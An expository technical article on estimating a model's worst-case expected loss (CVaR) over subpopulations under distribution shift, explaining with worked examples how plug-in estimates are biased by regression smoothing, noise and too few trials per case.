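# Estimating worst-case expected loss under distribution shift, and why plug-in estimates of robustness can be badly biased

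## What worst-case expected loss is and what must be estimated

The worst-case expected loss of a predictive model, or worst-case risk, is the model's highest average loss on any population in a stated family of populations. Under distribution shift, the people, documents or images that a model is used on differ from those its developers tested it on. Researchers in statistics and machine learning use worst-case risk to quantify robustness to such shifts before deployment, while the future population is still unknown. Most of the mathematics comes from finance. Worst-case risk is statistically difficult to estimate because it depends on a function that nobody observes.

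Suppose a hospital must decide whether to use a finished diagnostic model on next year's patients, and it has only one evaluation dataset. The model's average loss on that dataset describes the population the data came from, and perhaps no other. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) cites medical imaging models that underdiagnose underrepresented groups and clinical risk scores that lose accuracy from one hospital to the next. Testing at many sites would help, but it is expensive and sometimes impossible. *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria, 2021) gives the example of loan approvals, where no one could ethically force customers to change their spending habits to get a more varied test set.

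The problem is easier when the evaluator knows which population the model will be used on. Ulichney and Coston assume a sample of unlabelled cases from this target population and estimate the model's loss there. Worst-case risk is useful when the evaluator has no such sample and can only say how far the population might plausibly shift.

### Subpopulations and the conditional loss

A model $\theta$ takes an input $X$ and returns a prediction $\theta(X)$. The loss $\ell(\theta(X),Y)$ measures the error in that prediction relative to the true label $Y$. The usual loss for a classifier is 0/1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so its average is the error rate.

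Next the evaluator picks the attributes $Z$, the variables by which the future population may differ from the present one. These might be age and race, or the length of a prompt, and they can be continuous. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, define a subpopulation of size at least $\alpha$ as any distribution $Q$ for which the evaluation population $P$ splits into

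$$P_Z = a\,Q + (1-a)\,Q', \qquad a \ge \alpha,$$

where $Q'$ is whatever remains. An equivalent (and I think plainer) reading is a cap on reweighting: no value of $Z$ may become more than $1/\alpha$ times as common as it was. With $\alpha = 0.2$ the cap is five. A subpopulation need not be a group that anyone has a name for. All the men over 70 together with a third of the women under 30 would do, provided they add up to enough people.

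*Available Guardrails* (2026), a paper on models that may decline to answer, includes a shift that illustrates the cap. In CLINC, a collection of user requests, 6.25% of the evaluation pool is outside the system's scope, compared with 18.18% of the official test mixture, so out-of-scope requests are about 2.9 times as common in the test mixture. If nothing else changes, the test mixture is a subpopulation of size 1/2.9, or roughly 34% of the pool, and a worst-case figure at $\alpha = 0.34$ would have covered it, as long as scope was among the attributes.

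The choice of $\alpha$ is a judgement. Li and colleagues suggest basing it on a group that the evaluator already cares about. In their data on dosing the blood thinner warfarin, the smallest racial group aged 50 or over makes up 5% of patients, so they set $\alpha$ to 5%. Even a large $\alpha$ can change a conclusion. Jeong and Namkoong (2020), in *Assessing External Validity Over Worst-case Subpopulations*, study the same quantity for medical and social treatments. In one example, the effect varies across people as a normal distribution with mean −0.1 and standard deviation 1, where negative is good. The treatment helps on average, but leaving out the 10% of people who benefit most ($\alpha$ = 90%) makes the average effect harmful.

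Two more definitions complete the set-up. The conditional loss is the model's expected loss among cases that share the attributes $Z$, and worst-case risk is its highest average over the permitted subpopulations:

$$\mu^*(Z) = \mathbb{E}[\ell(\theta(X),Y)\mid Z], \qquad W_\alpha = \sup_{Q}\ \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim Q}[\mu^*(Z)].$$

At $\alpha = 1$ the only subpopulation is the whole population, and $W_1$ is the ordinary average loss.

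This definition lets the mix of attribute values change but assumes that what happens within each value stays the same. *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* (Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong, 2020) illustrates how this assumption can fail with the example of predicting reoffending from the type of crime. If income and location also matter but aren't measured, the same crime type can have different risks in different groups, and reweighting can't correct for this. In the experiments in *Available Guardrails*, when outcomes changed but the distribution of inputs didn't, the ratio of new to old input frequencies gave no information about the change.

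Reweighting a dataset also cannot provide information about cases the dataset does not contain, because a share of zero stays zero under any multiplier. Subbaswamy and colleagues note that data from an emergency department cannot reliably show how a model will perform in an intensive care unit, where events occur that never occur in the emergency department. Small groups pose a milder version of this problem. A group that makes up 5% of the data can make up at most a quarter of a subpopulation of size 0.2, so a good $W_{0.2}$ does not guarantee good performance for that group on its own. Jeong and Namkoong mention that fewer than 5% of participants in over 10,000 cancer trials funded by the US National Cancer Institute were non-white. They add that an unrepresentative study can still provide a warning, which seems right when its worst-case figure is bad. A good worst-case figure from a narrow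 dataset is weak evidence about anyone missing from it.

### The dual formula

Searching over every distribution $Q$ is impractical, but the search reduces to a choice of one number:

$$W_\alpha = \min_{\eta}\left\{\eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\mu^*(Z)-\eta)_+\big]\right\}.$$

Here $\eta$ is a trial threshold for the loss, and $(u)_+$ equals $u$ when $u$ is positive and 0 otherwise. The expectation is the average amount by which conditional losses exceed the threshold, counting cases below it as zero. Dividing by $\alpha$ turns this average over the whole population into an average over a fraction $\alpha$ of it.

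To see why the formula holds, take any permitted reweighting $w(Z)$, which lies between 0 and $1/\alpha$ and averages 1. For every $\eta$,

$$\mathbb{E}[w\mu^*] = \eta + \mathbb{E}[w(\mu^*-\eta)] \le \eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\mathbb{E}[(\mu^*-\eta)_+],$$

because the right-hand side drops the negative differences and gives each positive one the largest weight available. So any threshold at all, even a silly one, produces an upper bound on the loss of every subpopulation. The bound becomes exact when the weight is $1/\alpha$ everywhere above the threshold and 0 everywhere below. Since the weights must average 1, the cases above the threshold then have to make up a fraction $\alpha$ of the population, and $\eta$ has to be the $(1-\alpha)$-quantile of the conditional loss. The worst subpopulation is simply the $\alpha$-fraction of cases with the highest conditional losses, and $W_\alpha$ is their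 average.

In finance, this tail average is called conditional value-at-risk (CVaR). Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999) proved the minimisation formula for portfolio losses with continuous distributions in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*. Notation varies between papers, which confuses people. Subbaswamy and colleagues write $1-\alpha$ for the size of the subpopulation, so their $\alpha = 0.9$ means the worst tenth.

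### Four groups

If a classifier serves four groups of equal size with error rates of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, its average error is 0.3. The worst half of the population is the last two groups, so $W_{0.5}$ is 0.45. The worst quarter is the last group alone, so $W_{0.25}$ is 0.6.

The dual formula gives the same numbers. At $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\eta = 0.3$, only the last group's loss exceeds the threshold, by 0.3. The average excess over all four groups is 0.075. Dividing by 0.5 gives 0.15, and adding back the threshold gives 0.45. Thresholds of 0.1 and 0.4 both give 0.5, a valid but loose bound.

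At $\alpha = 0.4$ the boundary falls inside a group, so the worst 40% contains all of the last group and three fifths of the third, with an average loss of 0.4875. Rockafellar and Royset (2015), in *Superquantile/CVaR Risk Measures*, explain that CVaR differs from related measures by splitting the group at the threshold. The other measures either include the whole group, which gives 0.45 here, or leave it out, which gives 0.6.

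The calculations above used the groups' error rates. If an evaluator has only a column of zeros and ones recording which answers were wrong, and puts that column into the formula directly, the result at $\alpha = 0.25$ is 1.0. This is because errors make up 30% of all cases, so some quarter of the population consists entirely of errors. *Boosted CVaR Classification* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) shows that for a deterministic classifier, the CVaR of 0/1 losses always equals the average error divided by $\alpha$, capped at 1.

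The figure of 1.0 therefore adds no information to the average. A second classifier with an error rate of 0.3 in every group would also score 1.0, although no shift between the groups could raise its error rate. A larger sample would not help, because 30% of the cases would still be errors. The figure is calculated correctly, but it describes a population selected by the model's own mistakes, and hospitals do not admit patients that way.

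With continuous losses the failure is less obvious, and ranking people by observed loss can select the wrong ones. Duchi and colleagues construct a regression problem in which 15% of cases form a minority with noiseless labels and the other 85% have very noisy labels. The line with the lowest average loss has an expected loss of 1 on the minority and about 0.8 on the majority. But the largest individual losses tend to come from the majority because its labels are noisy, so the ranking mostly selects people whom the model serves comparatively well.

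### How the three quantities compare

In general,

$$\text{average loss} \;\le\; \text{CVaR of the conditional loss} \;\le\; \text{CVaR of individual losses}.$$

The left inequality holds because the whole population is itself one of the permitted subpopulations. For the right one, every reweighting by attributes is also a reweighting of individual cases, but individual cases admit many more, including those that separate right answers from wrong ones within a group. In the four-group example the values are:

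| Subpopulation size α | Average loss | CVaR of conditional loss (W_α) | CVaR of individual losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.4875 | 0.75 |
| 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

Kallus (2022), in *Treatment Effect Risk*, proves the same ordering for treatment effects, with the signs reversed because low effects are the bad ones. Nobody observes an individual's treatment effect, since each person either receives the treatment or does not, so Kallus uses the conditional effect to bound a quantity that cannot be determined directly. In model evaluation, by contrast, we observe the individual losses but must estimate the conditional loss.

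The gap between the columns also depends on which attributes are in $Z$, so a worst-case figure means little without a list of them. Adding variables to $Z$ can raise $W_\alpha$ but never lower it, and if $Z$ included the whole input and the label, the conditional loss would be the individual loss. In the warfarin data, Li and colleagues find that errors vary far more across combinations of age and race than across either variable alone.

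### Evaluating a model and training one

Much of the literature on worst-case loss concerns training. Duchi and colleagues look for the parameters $\theta$ that minimize $W_\alpha$. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) is a recent example with the same aim, for large models pre-trained on tables of data. An evaluator only needs to estimate $W_\alpha$ for a finished model, which someone else may have built.

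Evaluating a model is a narrower task than training one, and more tractable. Li and colleagues point out that the training procedure of Duchi and colleagues involves a convex program with $n^2$ variables at every gradient step, which means 100 million variables for 10,000 cases. Evaluation works with any model whose losses can be recorded on data not used to train it. But it requires a more accurate estimate. A training objective can be far off in absolute terms and still lead to a better model, whereas an evaluator who reports a loss of 0.3 when the true value is 0.6 misleads anyone who relies on the report.

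### The function that has to be learned

Each row of an evaluation dataset contains attributes and one loss. If patients with a certain age and history have a 0.6 chance of being misdiagnosed, the loss recorded for each of them is still either 0 or 1, and the dataset may contain only one such patient. Duchi and colleagues observe that repeated labels for the same input would help, as when several annotators label one image, but that repeated labels are not available for a unique individual.

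The usual answer is regression. Among all functions of $Z$, the conditional loss is the one with the smallest expected squared distance from the observed losses, so the evaluator fits a function $\hat\mu$ to predict losses from attributes, with whatever machine-learning method works best. Statisticians call $\mu^*$ a nuisance function: one that must be learned on the way to the answer but is not itself of interest. The plug-in estimate then treats $\hat\mu$ as if it were the truth. In the version that Li and colleagues describe, the evaluator fits $\hat\mu$ on one part of the data and computes, on the remaining $m$ cases,

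$$\widehat W_\alpha = \min_{\eta}\left\{\eta + \frac{1}{\alpha m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}(\hat\mu(Z_i)-\eta)_+\right\}.$$

This estimate can be wrong because of chance variation or bias. If we repeated the estimation on many fresh datasets, the standard error would be the spread of the resulting estimates, and the bias would be the difference between their average and the true $W_\alpha$. When an ordinary error rate of 0.3 is estimated from 10,000 cases, the standard error is about 0.005 and the bias is zero. A plug-in estimate might have a similarly small standard error but a bias of 0.05. A confidence interval built from the standard error alone would then be narrow and almost always miss the true value.

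*Semiparametric doubly robust targeted double machine learning* (2022), a review of estimators that depend on learned functions, explains that plug-in estimates generally have a first-order bias: errors in the learned function carry over to the estimate in full. When the target is the average of a regression function, the bias is the regression's bias averaged over the population. Flexible learners are biased partly by design, because regularisation smooths their predictions to keep them from fitting noise.

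Estimating worst-case risk is more complicated because $\hat\mu$ also determines which cases count as the worst. In the four-group example, the true value of $W_{0.25}$ is 0.6. A regression that predicts 0.3 for everyone gets the average loss exactly right but estimates $W_{0.25}$ as 0.3. One that memorises the individual losses on the cases it is scored on estimates it as 1.0.

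## How errors in the learned conditional loss bias the plug-in estimate

Real regressions fall between those two extremes. They miss some of the true differences between cases and add some false ones. Missing true differences makes a model look safer than it is, while adding false ones makes it look more fragile. Both errors can occur at once, and we can't tell from the final estimate which is larger.

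### The plug-in procedure

The evaluator fits $\hat\mu$ on one part of the data and puts its predictions for the other part into the dual formula. In the 2021 version of their paper, Li and colleagues also swap the two parts, repeat the calculation and average the results.

The dual formula uses only the attributes of the cases in the second part, so the plug-in does not use their observed losses. Those losses could show whether the predictions are accurate, and the debiased estimator does use them.

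Write $W_\alpha(\mu)$ for the worst-case risk computed as if $\mu$ were the conditional loss, and $\widehat W_\alpha(\mu)$ for the same quantity computed on a finite sample. The total error then has two parts:

$$\widehat W_\alpha(\hat\mu)-W_\alpha(\mu^*)=\big[\widehat W_\alpha(\hat\mu)-W_\alpha(\hat\mu)\big]+\big[W_\alpha(\hat\mu)-W_\alpha(\mu^*)\big].$$

The first bracket is sampling error, which would remain even if the evaluator knew the true conditional loss of every case. The second comes from using $\hat\mu$ in place of $\mu^*$.

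Sampling error also makes the estimate slightly too low on average. At any fixed threshold $\eta$, the sample version of the dual formula is unbiased. But the procedure picks the threshold that gives the lowest value in the sample, and the average of this minimum over samples cannot exceed the true minimum.

For a sense of scale, suppose the conditional loss follows a normal distribution across the population, with mean 0.30 and standard deviation 0.10, and take $\alpha=0.1$. The top tenth of a normal distribution averages 1.755 standard deviations above the mean, so the true worst-case risk is

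$$W_{0.1}=0.30+1.755\times0.10\approx0.476.$$

An evaluator who knew the conditional loss of ten cases would report the highest of the ten, which averages 0.454. With $m$ cases the bias is roughly $-(1-\alpha)/(2mf)$, where $f$ is the density of the conditional loss at the threshold. For a thousand cases it is about −0.0003, which is negligible next to the standard error of 0.006. The second bracket can be hundreds of times larger than this bias.

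### The first-order error

Let $\tau^*(Z)$ equal $1/\alpha$ on the true worst subpopulation and 0 elsewhere, so that $W_\alpha(\mu^*)=\mathbb{E}[\tau^*\mu^*]$. Let $\hat\tau(Z)$ do the same for the subpopulation that $\hat\mu$ ranks as worst, so that $W_\alpha(\hat\mu)=\mathbb{E}[\hat\tau\hat\mu]$. Each of these is the highest average that any permitted weighting can reach. Exchanging the weights can therefore only lower them:

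$$W_\alpha(\hat\mu)\ge\mathbb{E}[\tau^*\hat\mu],\qquad W_\alpha(\mu^*)\ge\mathbb{E}[\hat\tau\mu^*].$$

Subtracting gives a lower and an upper limit on the error:

$$\mathbb{E}[\tau^*(\hat\mu-\mu^*)]\;\le\;W_\alpha(\hat\mu)-W_\alpha(\mu^*)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}[\hat\tau(\hat\mu-\mu^*)].$$

On the left is the average error of $\hat\mu$ over the cases that truly have the highest losses. On the right is its average error over the cases that it selects. If $\hat\mu$ is close to $\mu^*$ and the worst subpopulation is clearly defined, the two sets of cases nearly coincide, and

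$$W_\alpha(\hat\mu)-W_\alpha(\mu^*)\approx\mathbb{E}\big[\tau^*(Z)\,(\hat\mu(Z)-\mu^*(Z))\big].$$

This is the first-order error. The plug-in estimate inherits the average error of $\hat\mu$ exactly where the loss is highest, at full size.

Jeong and Namkoong derive the same expression for treatment effects using Danskin's theorem, which gives the derivative of a minimum. The theorem lets them differentiate the dual formula with the threshold $\eta$ fixed at its optimal value, as long as that value is unique. A small systematic error in the conditional loss therefore changes the estimate to first order, but a small error in the threshold does not.

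In the example of four groups with error rates of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, the true answer at $\alpha=0.25$ is 0.6. If the regression predicts 0.5 for the last group and is right about the others, the plug-in estimate is 0.5. If it is wrong only about the first three groups, predicting 0.2, 0.1 and 0.4, the estimate is still 0.6. Errors outside the worst subpopulation do not affect the estimate until they change which cases count as worst. If the regression predicts 0.7 for the third group and is right about the others, the plug-in estimate uses the third group and equals 0.7. The estimate is then off by 0.1, which lies between the regression's error of zero on the group that is really worst and its error of 0.4 on the third group.

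The two limits also show that if the root-mean-square error of $\hat\mu$ is $r$, the plug-in can be off by at most $r/\sqrt\alpha$. A regression with $r=0.05, which most people would accept, could shift $W_{0.1}$ by up to 0.16. Li and colleagues prove bounds for the plug-in that grow even faster as $\alpha$ shrinks, in proportion to $1/\alpha$, and conjecture that the difficulty with small subpopulations is fundamental.

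### Flattened peaks

Regularisation pulls predictions towards the average of similar cases. This lowers the peaks of the estimated conditional loss and raises its valleys. The valleys don't affect worst-case risk, so the plug-in estimate understates it.

In the normal example, suppose $\hat\mu$ halves every deviation from the mean, so that a case with a true conditional loss of 0.50 gets a prediction of 0.40. The predictions then have a standard deviation of 0.05, and the plug-in estimate is $0.30+1.755\times0.05\approx0.388$. The predictions still rank every case correctly, so the whole shortfall of 0.088 is the average error on the worst tenth, which matches the first-order formula.

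Subbaswamy and colleagues warn that when subpopulations are very small, regularisation may smooth over rare regions with high loss, making the estimate too low unless the dataset is large. Cross-validation, the usual way to choose the amount of smoothing, offers limited protection. Suppose a classifier has an error rate of 0.30 on 95% of cases and 0.60 on the other 5%. A regression that misses the small group and predicts the overall average of 0.315 for everyone has a mean squared error of 0.2158, compared with 0.2115 for the true conditional loss. Most of the squared error in both comes from unpredictable variation in the 0–1 losses, so missing the group raises the mean squared error by only about 2%, but it lowers the plug-in estimate of $W_{0.05}$ from 0.60 to 0.315.

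A regression that is too simple has the same effect for a different reason. If a model's loss is high for both the youngest and the oldest patients, a straight line in age cannot fit it, however much data there is. The error bounds of Li and colleagues include a separate term for this error, the distance between the true conditional loss and the best function in the chosen class, which does not shrink as the sample grows.

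### Noise in the learned function

A regression that smooths too little has the opposite problem. Its predictions depend on which cases happened to be in the training half, and this chance variation spreads them out. Jeong and Namkoong illustrate how unstable learned functions can be. They reanalysed a survey experiment with 20,783 responses on attitudes to welfare spending, using linear models, random forests and boosted trees. The estimated conditional effects differed between methods by a factor of up to 25, with the largest differences at the edges of the data.

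Adding independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.10 to the true conditional loss in the normal example raises the standard deviation of the predictions to $\sqrt{0.10^2+0.10^2}\approx0.141$ and the plug-in estimate to 0.548.

The first-order formula does not predict this overstatement, because independent noise averages out to zero over the true worst tenth and the left-hand limit on the error is therefore zero. The overstatement comes from selection. A case can enter the top tenth of predictions because its conditional loss is high or because its noise is positive, and most selected cases have some of both. The selected cases' predictions average 0.548, while their true conditional losses average 0.424.

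Because the bias comes entirely from selection, it falls quickly as the noise falls. The overstatement is 0.021 when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05, and 0.0035 when it is 0.02. An evaluator can accept this bias if real differences between cases are large compared with the noise.

Noise causes a larger overstatement when a model is equally good everywhere. Suppose the conditional loss is 0.30 for every case, so the worst-case risk is 0.30 at every $\alpha$. The predicted losses now vary only because of noise, so the top tenth are the cases with the most positive noise. With a noise standard deviation of 0.02, the plug-in estimate is 0.335, an overstatement ten times as large as the same noise caused in the uneven model. With a standard deviation of 0.10, the estimate is 0.476.

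That last figure is also the correct answer for the uneven model in the normal example. A noisy regression could therefore make the estimated worst-case risk of a model with no weakness equal to the true worst-case risk of a model with a real one. This happens because a uniform model is equally bad on every subpopulation. With no unique worst subpopulation, the condition in Danskin's theorem fails, so the bias grows in proportion to the noise rather than to its square. Averages over a few trials or cases contain the same kind of noise.

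### Why better predictions do not remove the bias

Reducing the noise in the predictions can make the plug-in estimate too low instead of too high. In the normal example, the best predictor of the conditional loss given the noisy value moves each value halfway to the mean. This reduces the root-mean-square error from 0.10 to 0.071, but the plug-in estimate falls from 0.548 to 0.424, which takes it from 0.072 too high to 0.052 too low.

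| Learned function | Spread of predictions (SD) | Root-mean-square error | Plug-in estimate of W_0.1 | True average loss of the tenth it selects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.100 | 0 | 0.476 | 0.476 |
| With independent noise | 0.141 | 0.100 | 0.548 | 0.424 |
| With deviations halved | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.388 | 0.476 |
| Best predictor from the noisy values | 0.071 | 0.071 | 0.424 | 0.424 |

The function with halved deviations has half the root-mean-square error of the noisy one, yet its plug-in estimate is further from the truth. Squared error is the wrong measure here because it treats errors the same in all cases and in both directions, while worst-case risk depends on the average error in one tail.

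The cases selected by the best predictor have a true average loss of 0.424, as predicted. But they are not the worst cases, because the noisy values are not informative enough to identify those. This holds beyond the normal distribution. A predictor that is right on average at each level of its predictions averages over differences it cannot detect, and averaging can lower a CVaR but never raise it. So an evaluator who minimises prediction error with imperfect information gets an estimate that is too low, or at best correct.

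The errors from flattening and noise can also cancel. Halving the deviations and then adding independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.087 gives predictions that again have a standard deviation of 0.10. The plug-in estimate is 0.476, the correct value, but the cases it selects have a true average loss of 0.388. I would not count this as a success for the method, because anyone who used those cases to decide where the model needs work would be looking at mostly the wrong people.

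### Scoring a regression on its own training data

The split into two parts prevents another source of error. If the evaluator fits and scores $\hat\mu$ on the same cases, each prediction partly reflects the loss it is supposed to predict, so cases on which the model happened to fail get high predictions for that reason alone.

A random forest can produce this bias when it predicts losses for the cases it was trained on. It averages many decision trees, each trained on a random resample that contains any given case about 63% of the time. If the trees grow until every branch ends in cases with identical losses, every tree whose resample contains a case returns that case's own loss. Suppose a classifier has an error rate of 0.30 everywhere. The forest predicts a loss of about $0.63+0.37\times0.30=0.74$ for a case the classifier got wrong and about 0.11 for a case it got right. The top tenth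 then consists of errors, so the plug-in estimate of $W_{0.1}$ is at least 0.74, while the true value is 0.30. If the regression reproduced every loss exactly, the estimate would be the CVaR of individual losses, which is 1.0 here.

Splitting the data keeps a case's own loss from affecting its prediction, but it doesn't make the plug-in estimate unbiased, because $\hat\mu$ still carries noise from its training half. The crudest learner, a nearest-neighbour rule, copies the loss of the most similar training case. On fresh cases, about 30% of its predictions are 1 and the rest are 0, so the plug-in estimate of $W_{0.1}$ is still 1.0. Forests do better because they average over many neighbours, which reduces the noise.

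### Why more data may not rescue the confidence interval

All of these errors should shrink as the dataset grows, at least when the regression is flexible enough, but the confidence interval shrinks faster.

Sampling error falls in proportion to $n^{-1/2}$, so four times as much data halves it. A typical benchmark for flexible regressions is an error of order $n^{-1/4}$, which takes sixteen times as much data to halve. At $n=10{,}000$, these rates give 0.01 for sampling error and 0.1 for regression error. At a million, they give 0.001 and about 0.03. These are order-of-magnitude figures that leave out constants specific to the problem, but the ratio of regression error to sampling error rises from 10 to about 32. The larger dataset therefore produces a more precise estimate whose confidence interval may be even less likely to contain the true value.

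The regression's systematic error enters the estimate at full size, while independent noise matters only by changing which cases are selected as the worst. Tuning the regression for prediction trades systematic error against noise and typically leaves the two about equally large, so the estimate keeps a first-order bias, which shrinks more slowly than a second-order one.

Even a bias of one standard error reduces the coverage of a nominal 95% interval to 83%, and a bias of three standard errors reduces it to 15%. Resampling the second half of the data would not reveal the bias, because every resample would reuse the same $\hat\mu$.

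Kallus abandons the plug-in because of slow learning and regularisation bias, as do Subbaswamy and colleagues. Even the $n^{-1/4}$ benchmark can be optimistic. In one standard case that Kallus cites, the guarantee requires the learned function to have more than $d/2$ derivatives with $d$ attributes. Ten attributes would require more than five derivatives, and nobody knows whether a model's error rate varies that smoothly with a patient's history.

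### When the plug-in is good enough

When there are only a few discrete attributes and many cases for each combination, the evaluator can estimate the conditional loss by averaging the loss within each group, without machine learning. Each average has an error of order $n^{-1/2}$, and Subbaswamy and colleagues note that the plug-in estimate then converges at the ordinary rate.

If each of the four groups has 2,500 cases, the standard error of each group's error rate is at most 0.01. The worst group's rate of 0.6 is 0.3 above the next highest, so there is practically no chance of selecting the wrong group, and the plug-in estimate of $W_{0.25}$ is as trustworthy as an ordinary error rate. If the same 10,000 cases are spread evenly over 400 combinations of attributes, each combination has only 25. For a model with an error rate of 0.30 everywhere, the group averages would have a standard error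 of 0.09, almost as large as the noise that produced an apparent worst-case risk of 0.476.

A simulation in the later version of the paper by Li and colleagues covers a case of intermediate difficulty. The inputs are five independent standard normal variables, and the first is the sole attribute. A fixed linear rule determines the label, except that the label flips when the first variable exceeds 1.645, as it does in 5% of cases. The model under evaluation is another randomly chosen linear rule, and its loss is the hinge loss, a continuous penalty for answers that are wrong or only narrowly right. Because the data are artificial, Li and colleagues could calculate the true worst-case risk at $\alpha=0.3$ by brute force, using 150,000 values of the attribute and 100,000 draws of the other variables for each. The result was 0.647. They then estimated the risk 40 times at each sample size from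 1,000 to 256,000, doubling each time, with gradient-boosted trees as the regression. The estimates approached the true value as the sample grew.

This simulation almost certainly tests the plug-in estimator, not the corrected one introduced in the later version. Li and colleagues label the plotted estimate with the plug-in's symbol and split each sample into two equal halves, as the plug-in procedure requires. The 2021 version, which proposed only the plug-in, also mentions a simulation of how the plug-in estimate converges.

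The plug-in does well in this simulation, but the setting is easy. Boosted trees can learn a function of one variable well from a few thousand cases, and the subpopulation is large enough to limit the effect of their errors. The 5% of cases with flipped labels can make up at most a sixth of the worst 30%, so even if the trees understated the loss on those cases by 0.3, the estimate would fall by only about 0.05. The simulation also follows only one estimator, so it doesn't show how much a correction would have helped at any sample size.

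The conditional loss is usually harder to learn in applications. In 2021 Li and colleagues used the plug-in estimate on the warfarin data with every recorded patient feature as an attribute, including demographics, genetic markers and medication history. For all the dosing models they compared, the estimated error on the worst 5% of patients was about six times the average. The dataset has 4,788 patients, so the worst 5% is about 240 people, and the regression had to identify them from a very large number of possible combinations of attributes. The true ratio may well be about six. But if the regression smoothed out the highest losses, the true ratio is higher, and if its predictions were noisy, the true ratio could be a good deal lower.

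## Bias from few trials per case or few cases per group

Some evaluators can estimate conditional loss without regression, by averaging observed losses. They can run a language model many times on the same prompt, or compute an error rate for each of a hospital's few large patient groups. Averaging within each prompt or group doesn't smooth away peaks in the loss as regression can, so the only remaining source of error is noise, which makes the estimated worst-case loss too high on average.

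### Repeated trials of the same case

Banks face this problem when they estimate how much a portfolio might lose. *Sample Recycling for Nested Simulation with Application in Portfolio Risk Measurement* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual method, nested simulation, in three steps. The bank simulates many scenarios for, say, next month's interest rates and share prices. Within each scenario, it simulates $m$ possible continuations and averages the portfolio's losses over them. It then computes the CVaR, or another risk measure, from these averages as if they were exact. *Risk Quantification in Stochastic Simulation under Input Uncertainty* (Zhu, Liu and Zhou, 2015) gives an example outside finance, a call centre that must set its staffing before it knows how many calls will come. For a language model, the scenarios are prompts and the continuations are sampled answers.

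As with a noisy regression, selecting the cases with the highest averages biases the CVaR estimate upwards. But an estimated quantile can be biased upwards or downwards, depending on the loss function and the distribution of scenarios, as Risk and Ludkovski (2018) point out in *Sequential Design and Spatial Modeling for Portfolio Tail Risk Measurement*.

The size of the bias comes from Gordy and Juneja (2008), in *Nested Simulation in Portfolio Risk Measurement*. An earlier doctoral thesis by Shing-Hoi Lee had covered loss probabilities and quantiles, and they extended the analysis to CVaR. In the notation used here, with $m$ now counting trials per case, the leading term is

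$$\text{bias}\approx\frac{f(\eta)\;\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2\mid\mu^*=\eta]}{2\alpha m},$$

where $f(\eta)$ is the density of the conditional loss at the threshold and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single trial. (Their final formula omits the $1/\alpha$, which the preceding lines of their derivation require.)

Only cases near the threshold contribute to the bias. A case far above the threshold is selected regardless of the noise, so its errors average out, and a case far below it is not selected. The noise in an average of $m$ trials has a typical size of $\sigma/\sqrt m$, so the share of cases close enough to the threshold to cross it by chance is proportional to $1/\sqrt m$. The error each of these cases contributes is also proportional to $1/\sqrt m$, so the bias is proportional to $1/m$.

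Suppose the losses in the normal example, where the conditional loss has mean 0.30 and standard deviation 0.10, are failure rates of prompts. At the threshold for the worst tenth, a prompt fails 43% of the time, so a single trial has a variance of 0.245. The formula gives a bias of about 0.02 with 100 trials per prompt and 0.002 with 1,000.

### Ten trials per prompt

Now suppose that every prompt fails exactly 10% of the time, so the worst tenth of prompts also has a true failure rate of 10%. An evaluator who runs each prompt ten times will find that 7.0% of prompts fail three times or more and 19.4% fail exactly twice. The apparent worst tenth consists of all the prompts with three or more failures and enough of those that failed twice to make up the tenth. These prompts average 2.85 failures in ten trials, an apparent failure rate of 28.5%.

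Adding prompts does not help. With 1,000 prompts the estimate has a standard error of about one percentage point, and with 100,000 about a tenth of a point, but in both cases it centres on roughly 28.5%. Each new prompt brings its own ten noisy trials, so the share of prompts with three failures stays the same. Adding trials does help:

| Trials per prompt | Apparent failure rate of the worst tenth |
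|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 10 | 28.5% |
| 100 | 15.5% |
| 1,000 | 11.7% |

With one trial per prompt, the estimate is the CVaR of individual losses. Adding trials reduces the bias only as $1/\sqrt m$. The $1/m$ formula doesn't apply because it assumes that the true failure rates have a smooth density, and here every prompt's true failure rate equals the threshold. The bias is therefore proportional to the noise, as it is for any model that is equally good everywhere.

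### How to divide a fixed number of runs

With a fixed budget, more trials per case means fewer cases. Feng and Song (2020), in *Optimal Nested Simulation Experiment Design via Likelihood Ratio Method*, note that too few cases give a high variance and too few trials per case give a high bias. Gordy and Juneja find that, for a large budget, the number of trials per case should grow as the cube root of the budget and the number of cases as the two-thirds power. In their example, which estimates the probability of a large loss that occurs 1% of the time, it is best to divide 1,024 trials among more than 165 cases, with fewer than six trials in each. With 64 times the budget, the number of trials per case roughly quadruples and the number of cases increases about sixteenfold.

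Gordy and Juneja conclude that a small number of trials is often enough, but an evaluator of language models should not rely on that conclusion. Their portfolio has 100 positions whose pricing errors largely cancel, so the noise in one trial is about as large as the real variation between scenarios. In the normal example, the noise in one trial near the threshold is five times the real variation between prompts. Matching their ratio of noise to variation would take roughly 25 times as many trials.

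Even with the best split between scenarios and trials, halving the error takes about eight times the computation, compared with four times for an ordinary average. *Nested Multilevel Monte Carlo with Preintegration for Efficient Risk Estimation* (Xu and Wang, 2026) gets close to the ordinary rate for loss probabilities. Multilevel methods like this one run many scenarios with few trials, then use fewer scenarios to measure how much the answer changes when the number of trials increases. This makes large numbers of trials practical, but it doesn't change the bias at a given number of trials, which Gordy and Juneja derived.

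### Correcting the bias from few trials

The jackknife removes the leading term of the bias. If that term is proportional to $1/m$, where $m$ is the number of trials, it is twice as large in an estimate from half the trials. The evaluator computes the estimate from all the trials and from each half, then subtracts the average of the two half-estimates from twice the full estimate, which cancels the $1/m$ terms.

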